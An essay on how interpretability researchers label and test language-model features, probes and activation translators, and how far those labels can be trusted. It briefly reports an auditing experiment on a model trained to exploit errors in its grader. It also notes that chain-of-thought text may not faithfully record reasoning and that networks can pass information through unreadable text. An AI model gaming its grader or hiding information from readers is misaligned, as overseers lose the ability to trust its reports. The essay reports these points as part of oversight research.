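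The label "coffee" is exactly right about the strongest firings, which arguably matter most. If we count only the top 20, precision rises to 100%, but recall falls to 20%. Using the label this way is legitimate if its users know where the cutoff is. Anthropic's researchers have acknowledged the difficulty, saying in a passage that Ronge and colleagues quote that some mixing of meanings "may be hiding in low activations".

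The choice of texts matters too, because a feature that fires on the letters "coff" would look like an excellent coffee feature in a collection of café reviews.

### Calling it G0034

Long before sparse autoencoders existed, McDermott (1976) warned his fellow AI researchers in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that they could mislead themselves with "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that a programmer gives to part of a program as a reminder of what it is for. In a summary of the paper, Paine (2009) explains that a mnemonic is wishful when it describes what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

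McDermott imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. Until he justifies the name, he is begging the question and may "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott says he should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

A program can pass this test. McDermott, an AI researcher who admitted to making such mistakes himself, didn't think G0034 was bound to disappoint. He asked only that the name not count as evidence.

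His test is easy to apply to a labeled feature because catalogs already number their features. If a coffee feature is called only F20417, there is still a record of the passages that activate it, its direction, and how the output changes when someone turns it up or down. Someone who has never seen the label can study this record and propose a name.

A new reader who couldn't see the old labels would probably give the same name to the better of the two coffee features that Ronge and colleagues examined, because the words that activate it come from three languages and have little in common except coffee. The other feature would lose its name once the reader saw that it also fires on "coffin". In the invented example, the top 20 snippets would suggest "coffee" again, while a random sample from all 200 firings would include the tea. So hiding the label isn't enough if the new reader sees the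 same skewed evidence.

The timing also differs. McDermott's researcher names his loop before it has done anything to justify the name, whereas researchers label a feature only after it has fired on something. The label is less likely to reflect a hope, though it may well be a hasty guess. A probe is closer to McDermott's case, since the researcher names the concept before training the probe.

### Mitchell's revival of the warning

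In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revives the phrase "wishful mnemonics" for newer AI systems. One of her examples is an IBM executive's boast that the company's Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. She also extends the warning to the names of tests. Researchers had given names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation" to tests of much narrower skills, and when machines outscored people, headlines announced that machines understood language better than people.

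Mitchell argues that such words, often defended as harmless shorthand, mislead the public and can unconsciously influence how experts think about their own systems. The headlines support her first claim, but the second is harder to prove. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and spreading. They consider the terms often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them, such as that a model has to reason in ordinary language, can narrow research. Counting words shows how many people are exposed to the risk, but can't show that anybody was misled.

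Some of the 2021 examples are now dated. Mitchell objected to the word "learning" partly because machines so often failed to transfer what they had learned to a new setting. The mathematician Steven Strogatz raised that point with her in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and she said she no longer knew how to talk about transfer in a system "trained on everything". A name can start out wishful and become accurate. McDermott allowed for this when he wrote that the researcher begs the question only "until proven innocent".

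In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Mitchell shows a photograph of a monkey that seems to be smiling, though its expression signals terror. She urges researchers to watch for their own habit of seeing human qualities in other things, and to design control experiments that could prove them wrong. One control for a coffee feature would be texts that resemble its strongest cases in every way except that they aren't about coffee. Another would be texts about coffee that never use the word.

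She has also extended the complaint to the name of the whole field, suggesting in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" could be called AI's "original sin". Two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had wanted to call it "complex information processing". In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, by a journalist who had learned McDermott's phrase from Mitchell, applied the phrase to the "chain of thought" that models write before they answer. The journalist accepts that writing this text improves the answers but doubts that it faithfully records how the model reached them. In one experiment the article describes, strings of dots worked in place of the text, so a procedure can evidently work well under a name that misdescribes how it works.

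### From firing to meaning

A one-word label doesn't tell readers how much evidence there is behind it. Someone who sees "coffee" next to a feature might take it in any of these ways:

1. The feature fires on coffee.
2. The feature carries information about coffee.
3. The network uses the feature as a sign of coffee.
4. The feature means coffee.
5. The network has an attitude to coffee, such as wanting some or believing that there is some.

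To show that a feature *fires on* coffee, one has to count how often it fires in a fair sample of texts about coffee. Automated labeling checks something close to this, though the texts where the feature fires most strongly aren't a fair sample on their own.

To show that the feature *carries information* about coffee, one also needs texts about other things. A feature that fires on every text fires on every coffee text, but its firing doesn't help distinguish those texts from the rest. In the invented example, learning that the feature has fired raises the chance that a snippet is about coffee from 1% to 40%, which is a lot of information. But information of this kind is common. The same firing probably also raises the chance that the snippet mentions mornings, mugs or milk. A feature's failure to fire can be informative too. If the "cup" feature described earlier doesn't fire on a text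 about a cup, the text probably involves coffee.

To show that the network *uses* the feature as a sign of coffee, one has to intervene. One could switch the feature off while the network reads ordinary texts about coffee, and check whether it gets worse at predicting words like "espresso" and "caffeine" but not at predicting anything else. Turning a feature up is more common but gives weaker evidence. Ronge and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation. Before the change, the model answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street. Afterward, it suggested walking across the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output in a way that suits its name, but a feature for bridges alone would have had the same effect, and an activation that high is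 far outside the feature's normal range.

A feature that *means* coffee must be able to fire by mistake. Its firings on the 70 snippets about tea are mistakes if it means coffee, but correct if it means coffee or tea. The counts and the results of any intervention are the same under both interpretations. Choosing between them requires a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another, unless Searle is right that readers supply the meaning.

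An *attitude* requires still more. A person may believe that there is coffee, hope that there is, or fear that there isn't. All three thoughts involve coffee, but they play different parts in what the person does next. So even if a feature undoubtedly meant coffee, that would not show that the network wanted any. Few people would make this mistake about coffee, but a label such as "deception" makes it easy to conclude that a network intends to lie because one of its features fires on stories about liars.

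### Names as working hypotheses

The main reason to name features, rather than leave them with serial numbers, is to make them searchable. The largest autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. With labels, a researcher who wonders why a model keeps recommending coffee can search for "coffee" and test the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, this search should turn up both of the features that Ronge and colleagues studied, one of which is misnamed. Even so, testing a handful of candidates and rejecting the bad ones is far less work than testing a million.

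On this view, a label is a working hypothesis about what a feature responds to, and Anthropic's researchers have described automated labels this way. Quanta Magazine similarly defends the word "reasoning", arguing that people have to call it something while they find out what it is. Drivers use the word "horsepower" without taking it literally.

This is a good defense of using labels to find features, but it doesn't justify treating the labels as findings. A search for "coffee" will miss any coffee feature labeled "morning routines", so an empty result doesn't show that the network has no such feature. And once people copy a label into a diagram or headline without its score, it no longer works as a hypothesis, because readers can't tell a good guess from a poor one.

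*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like language about AI, recommends terms that describe only what a system has been shown to do. For a feature, that might be "fires on words for coffee in three languages". This is awkward as a search term, so a catalog could keep the short name and print the precision and recall beside it.

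## How well do the names hold up when they are tested?

Researchers test labels mainly by checking whether a part of a network fires on what its label describes, and by changing the part to see whether the output changes to match the label. Either result needs a comparison, because a label can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

### Probes that can learn nonsense

Probes were the first to run into this problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They trained probes to read from these vectors which of 45 parts of speech a word was. Then they invented a *control task*, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random. "Dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. They trained the same kinds of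 probe to reproduce these meaningless tags, with the following accuracy:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |

The probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network, and it learned the random tags almost as well as the real part-of-speech tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors contain parts of speech in any interesting sense. The linear probe, which only multiplies and adds, did just as well on the real tags and much worse on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on real and random tags *selectivity*, and think a good probe should have a lot of it.

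Later researchers found faults in the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that *love* can be a noun or a verb, but every word in the control task has only one tag, so the best possible probe just memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the vectors come from a network with random weights. This accuracy therefore depends on the vectors too, presumably because a probe has to recognize a word before it can recall the word's tag. Low selectivity doesn't prove that a property is absent, but the comparison is easy to run and researchers still make it, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

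### A neuron with three meanings

Labels based on a unit's strongest examples can also mislead because the examples depend on which texts are searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual units, or *neurons*, in the last layer of Google's language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels included people taking things out of pockets and coats. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron was for.

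To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in only 14% of the sets drawn at random, so they weren't just imagining patterns. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction, which nobody had reason to think was meaningful. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections of text.

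Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. It puts similar sentences near each other, and each collection occupies its own region. Similarly, the ten northernmost households in a city would probably be neighbors with a good deal in common, and the ten northernmost in another city would have something else in common, but neither similarity would have much to do with being in the north.

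The obvious precaution is to use varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from a collection of many smaller datasets and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. This helps, but it can't rule out that a neuron would look different on other kinds of text.

### Checking GPT-4's labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They picked 300 labels at random from those that scored at least 0.8. (They report about 1,700 such labels, while Feldhus and Kopf report about 1,000.) For each label, a language model wrote sentences containing what the label described. The researchers also searched a large body of text for whatever else made the neuron fire.

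The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and only 50% of the things they fired on fit the labels. (Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, the reverse of the coffee example, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires.) The neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels still did much better than chance. They averaged 0.56 on a combined measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00 when the researchers attached them to random neurons.

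Labels with such high scores could be wrong so often because each score was based on only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to 2001.

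The researchers then tested whether the model used the neurons as their labels suggested, with a procedure called an *interchange intervention*. For a neuron labeled "years", for example, they could run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They would then run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

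Huang and colleagues carried out such interventions on groups of neurons with similar labels, covering numbers, verbs, times and places. The model's tasks included converting units and naming capitals. Neurons chosen by label affected the answers about as much as neurons chosen at random. Neurons labelled for numbers were the only exception, and their effect was modest.

The labels were bad at locating the neurons that mattered. When the researchers instead picked the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words, the answers changed much more often. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. But changing a single neuron never changed the answer in any task they tried, so it may be unreasonable to expect a label for one neuron to pass this kind of test.

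The labels are also often vague. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". With a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether lasagna counts. A vague label is harder to refute than a precise one, but that doesn't make it a better label.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would give them better parts to label than single neurons. To see whether the usual scores measure anything that a network has learned, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on networks with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each model:

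- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the average and spread of the originals
- the trained model with random weights everywhere except in the steps that turn words into vectors and vectors back into words
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the vector for each word it read

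They picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder and had a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights label them. To score a label, they marked words in a set of passages. In some passages the feature had fired on the marked words, and in others it had not. The Llama model then used the label to judge which passages were marked correctly. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

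In smaller models, the random networks did worse than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, their scores overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5.

A high score is evidence of learned meaning only if a network that had learned nothing would probably score lower. A doctor learns nothing from a pregnancy test that is also positive for men, even if the patient is pregnant. Likewise, a high average score for a batch of labels doesn't show that the features come from anything the network learned.

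It may seem odd that a random network has features to label at all. But random weights can scramble the vectors for different words without erasing the differences between them. Suppose that a layer multiplies the vector for "a cup with coffee" by some arbitrary grid of weights, W. It follows from the rules of multiplication that

W(3, 4, 2) = 5 × W(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × W(0, 0, 1)

The coffee and cup directions have changed, but there are still two, with the same strengths of 5 and 2, so an autoencoder may well find them again. Real layers also do things that this calculation leaves out. Heap and colleagues ran small simulations in which random layers seemed to preserve such structure and even sharpen it, though they leave open how much either effect explains their main result.

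The published examples of features from random networks look much as one would expect. One feature, in an untrained model, fired on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical teaching equipment and running shoes. Its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". Another fired on the word "Christian" and had a label that mentioned religion, but two of the three passages that activated it most strongly were about Hans Christian Andersen.

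Many labels for random networks are accurate, however. One feature was labelled as firing on the word "papers", and it did. The feature carries information about the text, but the network has learned nothing about papers and can't do anything sensible with that information.

Trained networks should differ in having features that are more abstract, so Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature fires. They took the passages that excite a feature most and worked out the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct word or piece of a word. They then calculated the *entropy* of these shares:

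H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the random networks, it was usually lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

A feature that fires on a jumble of unrelated words has high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract. Features in the noise control were like this, and their labels scored badly. In the random networks, labels generally got worse as features fired on a wider range of words. Only the trained network had features that fired on many different words *and* had labels that predicted the firing well. These features are much better evidence of learning than the average score, and a feature that responds to coffee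 in three languages is a natural candidate.

The result covers only one family of models, and earlier work on single-layer networks and chess-playing networks did find clear differences between trained and random ones. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail to find anything a network learned in training. They recommend comparing every set of scores with those from a random network, which seems like a minimum requirement.

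### What happened when others tried Anthropic's method

One way around the problem is to test how a feature affects the output, since a random network has no sensible output to change. Ronge and colleagues apply two conditions from Freiesleben to Llama 3.1 8B. The first is that a part must be active when the concept appears in the input. The second, which tests the effect on the output, is that manipulating the part must change the concept's role in the prediction.

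In Freiesleben's example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it means the network can no longer solve common addition problems.

Taken literally, the first condition is too easy to meet. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that was active on about 97% of all words and word pieces. So a fair test also has to check that a feature is inactive when the concept is absent.

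The better of their two coffee features passed such a check, at least on a small scale. The researchers wrote four groups of sentences, ranging from quantum physics to cappuccino, and the feature's activation rose from each group to the next. It missed some coffee terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema". When they turned the feature down, the model described a Brazilian crop served at Swedish breakfasts as "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee", and then talked about vitamins.

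This was part of a successful reproduction of Anthropic's main findings on a model anyone can inspect. The method also worked for some more abstract labels. When the researchers turned up a feature for regret, mourning and sadness, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. Turning up a feature for "would have" and similar phrases filled an answer about photosynthesis with hypotheticals. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

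Other labels failed. Like the feature that fired on "coffin" as well as "coffee", a feature with a label about Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". A third feature was supposed to respond to "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also responded to exposure in photography. Turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a text about camera settings.

These features are less erratic than their labels make them look. The coffin feature meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for the letters "coff", so the label is wrong, and a better one would be easy to write. But even with an accurate label, a feature for "coff" would disappoint anyone hoping to find human concepts inside the model.

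Ronge and colleagues also found that labels distinguish poorly between similar features. Over 150 features in the model have labels that mention coffee, including five in layer 18. The researchers chose ten terms to match each of these five labels, such as "Urban roast bar" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. Only two of the five features responded more strongly to their own terms than the other four did. The feature labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

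Steering was often unpredictable. The model originally named baseball as its favorite sport. When the researchers turned up a tennis feature a little, it switched to soccer, and it mentioned tennis only when they turned the feature up further. A feature for the effects of coffee on health made the model choose coffee at a setting of 5, but at 6 it chose hot tea first. Turning up a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and no setting the researchers tried produced a pigeon.

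These examples are worrying for anyone who wants to control a model by steering it, but they are weaker evidence against the labels. Each result is a single continuation from a fixed random seed, and a small push in almost any direction might switch a model from baseball to soccer. A robin is also arguably an airborne topic. The researchers looked for problems and found them easily, which matters for safety, but they didn't try to measure how common such failures are.

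Steering also differs from the test in Freiesleben's addition example, which removes a part. Turning a feature down hard may push it below zero, which never happens on its own. And if turning up a coffee feature makes a model talk about coffee, this shows that the feature *can* affect the output in the right way, but it doesn't show that it normally does.

Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic's own researchers found evidence of a gap between how strongly a feature fires and how much it affects the output. The researchers compared two ways of predicting what would happen to the output if they switched a feature off. A direct estimate of the feature's influence was a much better guide than the strength of its firing, and automated labels are based entirely on firing.

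### From Austin to Sacramento

The best evidence for the labels comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

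To find out, the researchers built a *replacement model*, in which about 30 million features replace some of the original model's units and imitate them, while the rest of the model stays the same. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method in detail. The researchers then traced which features contributed to which others on the way to the answer and drew the result as an *attribution graph*. They labeled the features by reading the passages that activate them and grouped related ones by hand.

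In the graph for this sentence, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut and the two-step route at the same time.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Turning down the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they turned down the "say a capital" group, the model no longer answered with capitals.

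Then they gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified a group of "California" features. They returned to the sentence about Dallas, turned down the "Texas" features and turned on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places worked too, though the researchers sometimes had to intervene more strongly if the place wasn't a US state.

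This is a harder test than turning up a coffee feature and getting text about coffee, because the later parts of the network have to treat the new features as they treated the "Texas" ones and produce the right capital. A feature that only promoted the word "California" would not produce "Sacramento". The researchers also chose their labels and groups before they saw the interventions' results, so they couldn't adjust the names to fit.

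Another possible explanation is that the "California" features promote "Sacramento" directly, whatever the question. The researchers found a direct connection of this kind from "Texas" to "Austin". One could check by making the same swap in a sentence about the state's largest city, where the answer should be Los Angeles. A purely direct route is already less likely because "say a capital" matters so much.

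An experiment on rhyme makes it harder to attribute such results to brute force. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model write a different line ending in "habit". The same kind of intervention had an effect only at the line break, where the features were active.

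The labels are still approximate. Lindsey and colleagues call them "very rough interpretations", and one of the "Texas" features responds to texts about law and government in Texas. The swap therefore supports the group's label better than the label of any one feature.

The researchers estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The estimate measures how often the researchers could account for an answer. It doesn't measure how many of their labels were right, since a label may well be correct in a graph that nobody can make sense of.

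### Which labels passed which tests

| Label | Does the part fire on what the label describes? | Does changing the part have a matching effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, from a linear probe on ELMo (Hewitt and Liang) | Yes, and much better than for random tags | Not tested |
| High-scoring labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL (Huang and colleagues) | On 64% of examples, with many other firings | About as often as for random neurons, except for numbers |
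| Labels for features in random Pythia models (Heap and colleagues) | Often, but mainly for single words | Not tested |
| "Mentions of coffee and related terms" in Llama 3.1 (Ronge and colleagues) | Yes, in three languages | Yes |
| "References to coffee" in Llama 3.1 (Ronge and colleagues) | Yes, but also on "coffin" | Yes, but for "coff" |
| The "Texas" group in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Roughly | Yes, including the swap with California |

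The two labels that did well in both columns have concrete subjects, and researchers chose both as good examples. No study in the table measured how often a randomly chosen autoencoder feature passes both tests, so we can't assume that most labels in a catalog are as good as "Texas" or as bad as "references to coffee".

Researchers also test what a feature does much less often than they test when it fires. In Feldhus and Kopf's survey, eleven studies scored labels by having a language model use them to predict activations, and only three by intervening in the network. Predicting activations is very similar to the test on which random networks did about as well as trained ones.

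## When a second model translates activations into sentences, whose meaning is it?

A label describes one feature, and a layer may have tens of thousands. To learn what a network is doing at a given moment, a researcher would have to read many labels and guess how they fit together. Newer methods don't use labels. Instead, researchers feed activations from one language model, the *target*, into a second, which answers questions about them or describes them in prose.

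The second model can write fluent English and has learned a lot about restaurants, capitals and coffee, so it could produce a sensible sentence with very little information from the activations.

### Putting questions to a vector

Inside a language model everything is a vector, so researchers can replace one with another from elsewhere. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, relies on this. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The researcher runs the target on a text, saves the activations for the last piece of a word, and pastes them into the translator while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Whatever the translator writes next counts as its reading of the vector. If the translator is a copy of the target, it needs no extra training.

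A later method, LatentQA, does train the translator, using conversations in which researchers already know something about what the target will do. In an example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, a user tells the assistant to build its next response around a paradox in quantum mechanics. The translator receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes.

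In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained translators on more varied tasks, including predicting the text around an activation, and found that each addition helped. In their main example, the target model plays Taboo and must get the user to guess the word "tree" without using it. The translator, which they call an *activation oracle*, reveals both the goal and the word.

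This is impressive, because the translator can't have copied a word that the target never wrote. But it might have recovered the hints from the activations and guessed the word from them, as a listener in Taboo is meant to do.

### Where the answers come from

Suppose the target is given a sentence about Alice, and the translator correctly answers from the activations that she comes from Peru. The researchers hope to find out whether the target has learned this fact about Alice. But the activations may preserve only the words of the sentence, with the translator supplying the fact from what it has learned itself. Li and colleagues call information *privileged* if it can be obtained by inspecting the target's internals but not just by prompting the target.

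They first checked whether the usual tests require any. These tests ask, for example, for the currency of a country that the input mentions. The researchers gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model, along with the input text and no activations. The average scores over six kinds of question were:

| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
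| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst even though it got one attempt for every layer of the translator, and a single correct attempt was enough.

Next, they trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations, and gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 64%. Translators' scores on these tests therefore can't show that they do anything other than rebuild the input, though this result doesn't prove that they do rebuild it.

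To separate the target's knowledge from the translator's, the researchers invented people and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, each person's details fit the stereotypes associated with their name. The LatentQA translator, which had never seen the biographies, got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people and trained a new target, the translator got 3%. Its answers matched the original details more often than the shuffled ones, though the new target had learned only the shuffled ones. If the target had learned that a man with an Italian name came from Korea, the translator would still have tended to answer Italy.

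In a third version, the names and details were all made up, and both methods scored zero on every question. That seems a harsh test, since the translator had to produce answers it had never been trained on. In a more telling reverse experiment, the researchers trained the translator on facts about the made-up people and gave it activations from a target model that had not been trained on them. Those activations should have contained none of the facts, but the translator still gave the "right" answer 27% of the time on average. Some of those hits were presumably luck, because each question had few possible answers.

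Li and colleagues tested only two fairly small models and don't conclude that translation is useless. They suggest using inputs on which the target and the translator would give different answers, and checking whether the target's activations change the translator's answer. The problem also affects newer methods, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists rebuilding the input text as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

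### Turning the description back into numbers

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders take a different approach, in which nobody asks the translator a question or needs to know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pair the translator with a *reconstructor*, a second language model that sees only the translator's description and tries to recover the original activations from it. Both start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Training goes as follows:

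1. The researchers cut off texts at random points and record the target's activations for the last piece of a word.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each shortened text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next.
3. The translator learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists.
4. The lists are then set aside. The translator writes several descriptions of each new activation vector, and earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original. The reconstructor keeps learning too.

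In the second step, Claude sees the text but not the activations, and the researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking what a model must be thinking. So the translator starts out imitating one model's guesses about another. A penalty in the fourth step also discourages it from straying too far from its earlier way of writing.

The researchers measure success by this score:

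1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an original vector, ĥ is the reconstructor's version of it, and h̄ is the average of all the originals. In the coffee example, the vectors were (3, 4, 2) with coffee and (0, 0, 2) without, so their average is (1.5, 2, 2), and the squared distance from each vector to the average is 6.25. Suppose the reconstructor turns "a cup with coffee" into (3, 3, 2) and "an empty cup" into (0, 1, 2). Each squared error is 1, and the score is 1 − 1/6.25 = 0.84. If both descriptions were "a cup", the best the reconstructor could do is give the average both times, which would score 0.

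The real systems scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the third step and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. A description vague enough to fit any text would score zero, so these scores rule out one worry about fluent translators.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The score depends only on vectors. If the translator always wrote "tea" where it now writes "coffee", and the reconstructor learned to read it that way, the score would still be 0.84. The words keep roughly their usual meanings because both models began as copies of a model trained on human writing, and because the training in the third step used readable English. When the researchers skipped that step in early experiments, some translators' text became garbled while their scores rose, so two networks can evidently exchange information well through text that no person can read.

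The researchers looked for such a code in the finished system by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information isn't hidden in the exact wording. But if the descriptions consistently said "coffee" instead of "tea", the swap would survive translation into French. To detect it, someone has to compare the descriptions with the text the target model was processing.

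When the researchers did this, they found that a substantial share of the claims were false, and further training didn't reduce that share. For instance, the translator's description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific source that wasn't in the text. Claims were more often right when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words rather than appearing once.

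Errors like this can survive because a false claim still helps the reconstructor if it is close to the truth. On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim on a related subject hurt it more than deleting a false claim unrelated to the text. The pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

Reconstruction doesn't solve the problem that Li and colleagues found, either. The reconstructor consists of the target's own early layers, so a description that quoted the input would let it recover the activations very well. The descriptions do sometimes quote the input, though they can't reproduce all of it because they are limited to about 500 tokens and the texts were longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concede that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to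 show that descriptions become more informative.

The translator's own knowledge is even harder to exclude. In one experiment, the target was a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers. The target's training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of those errors. The translator sometimes named the study, even though the study appeared in none of the texts used to train it as a translator. Sparse autoencoder features trained on the same kind of generic text revealed the target's individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea behind them.

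However, the translator had started as a copy of that model, so it had the Oxford study in its own weights. Some evidence suggests that the activations mattered too. Translators for a later layer also started from the same model, but they mentioned only the individual habits and not the errors in grading. A direct check would be to give the translator activations from an ordinary model and see whether it still mentions Oxford. Where the information came from matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a particular vector is about, but hardly matters to someone auditing the model, because either way the translator has exposed something that the model learned.

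### A bilingual reader at the slot

Suppose a woman who reads Chinese and English stands outside Searle's room and translates each slip into excellent English as it comes out. The people around her learn that the customer didn't eat his hamburger, but the man inside understands no more than he did before. If a slip is smudged, she may fill in "hamburger" from what she knows about restaurants, and nobody who depends on her translation will notice.

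Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, gives a similar example with a brain in place of the room. Goedecke doesn't read German well enough to pick out the verbs. A mind-reader who knows German could combine Goedecke's reactions to various strings of letters to find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees a German verb. The pattern would be real, but only the mind-reader would know that the words are verbs. Goedecke concludes that the more sophisticated the tool, the less we should trust it to reveal what the model has learned.

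A readable translation is no evidence that the target model understands anything. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the method would turn activations into text whether or not they deserve to be called thoughts.

The comparison fails in two ways. Chinese speakers already know what the slips mean and can correct the woman if she gets one wrong, but activations have no such community of readers. The woman also sees only finished slips, while researchers can alter the target's activations partway through its computation and observe the effect, so they can check a translation without relying on another reader's opinion.

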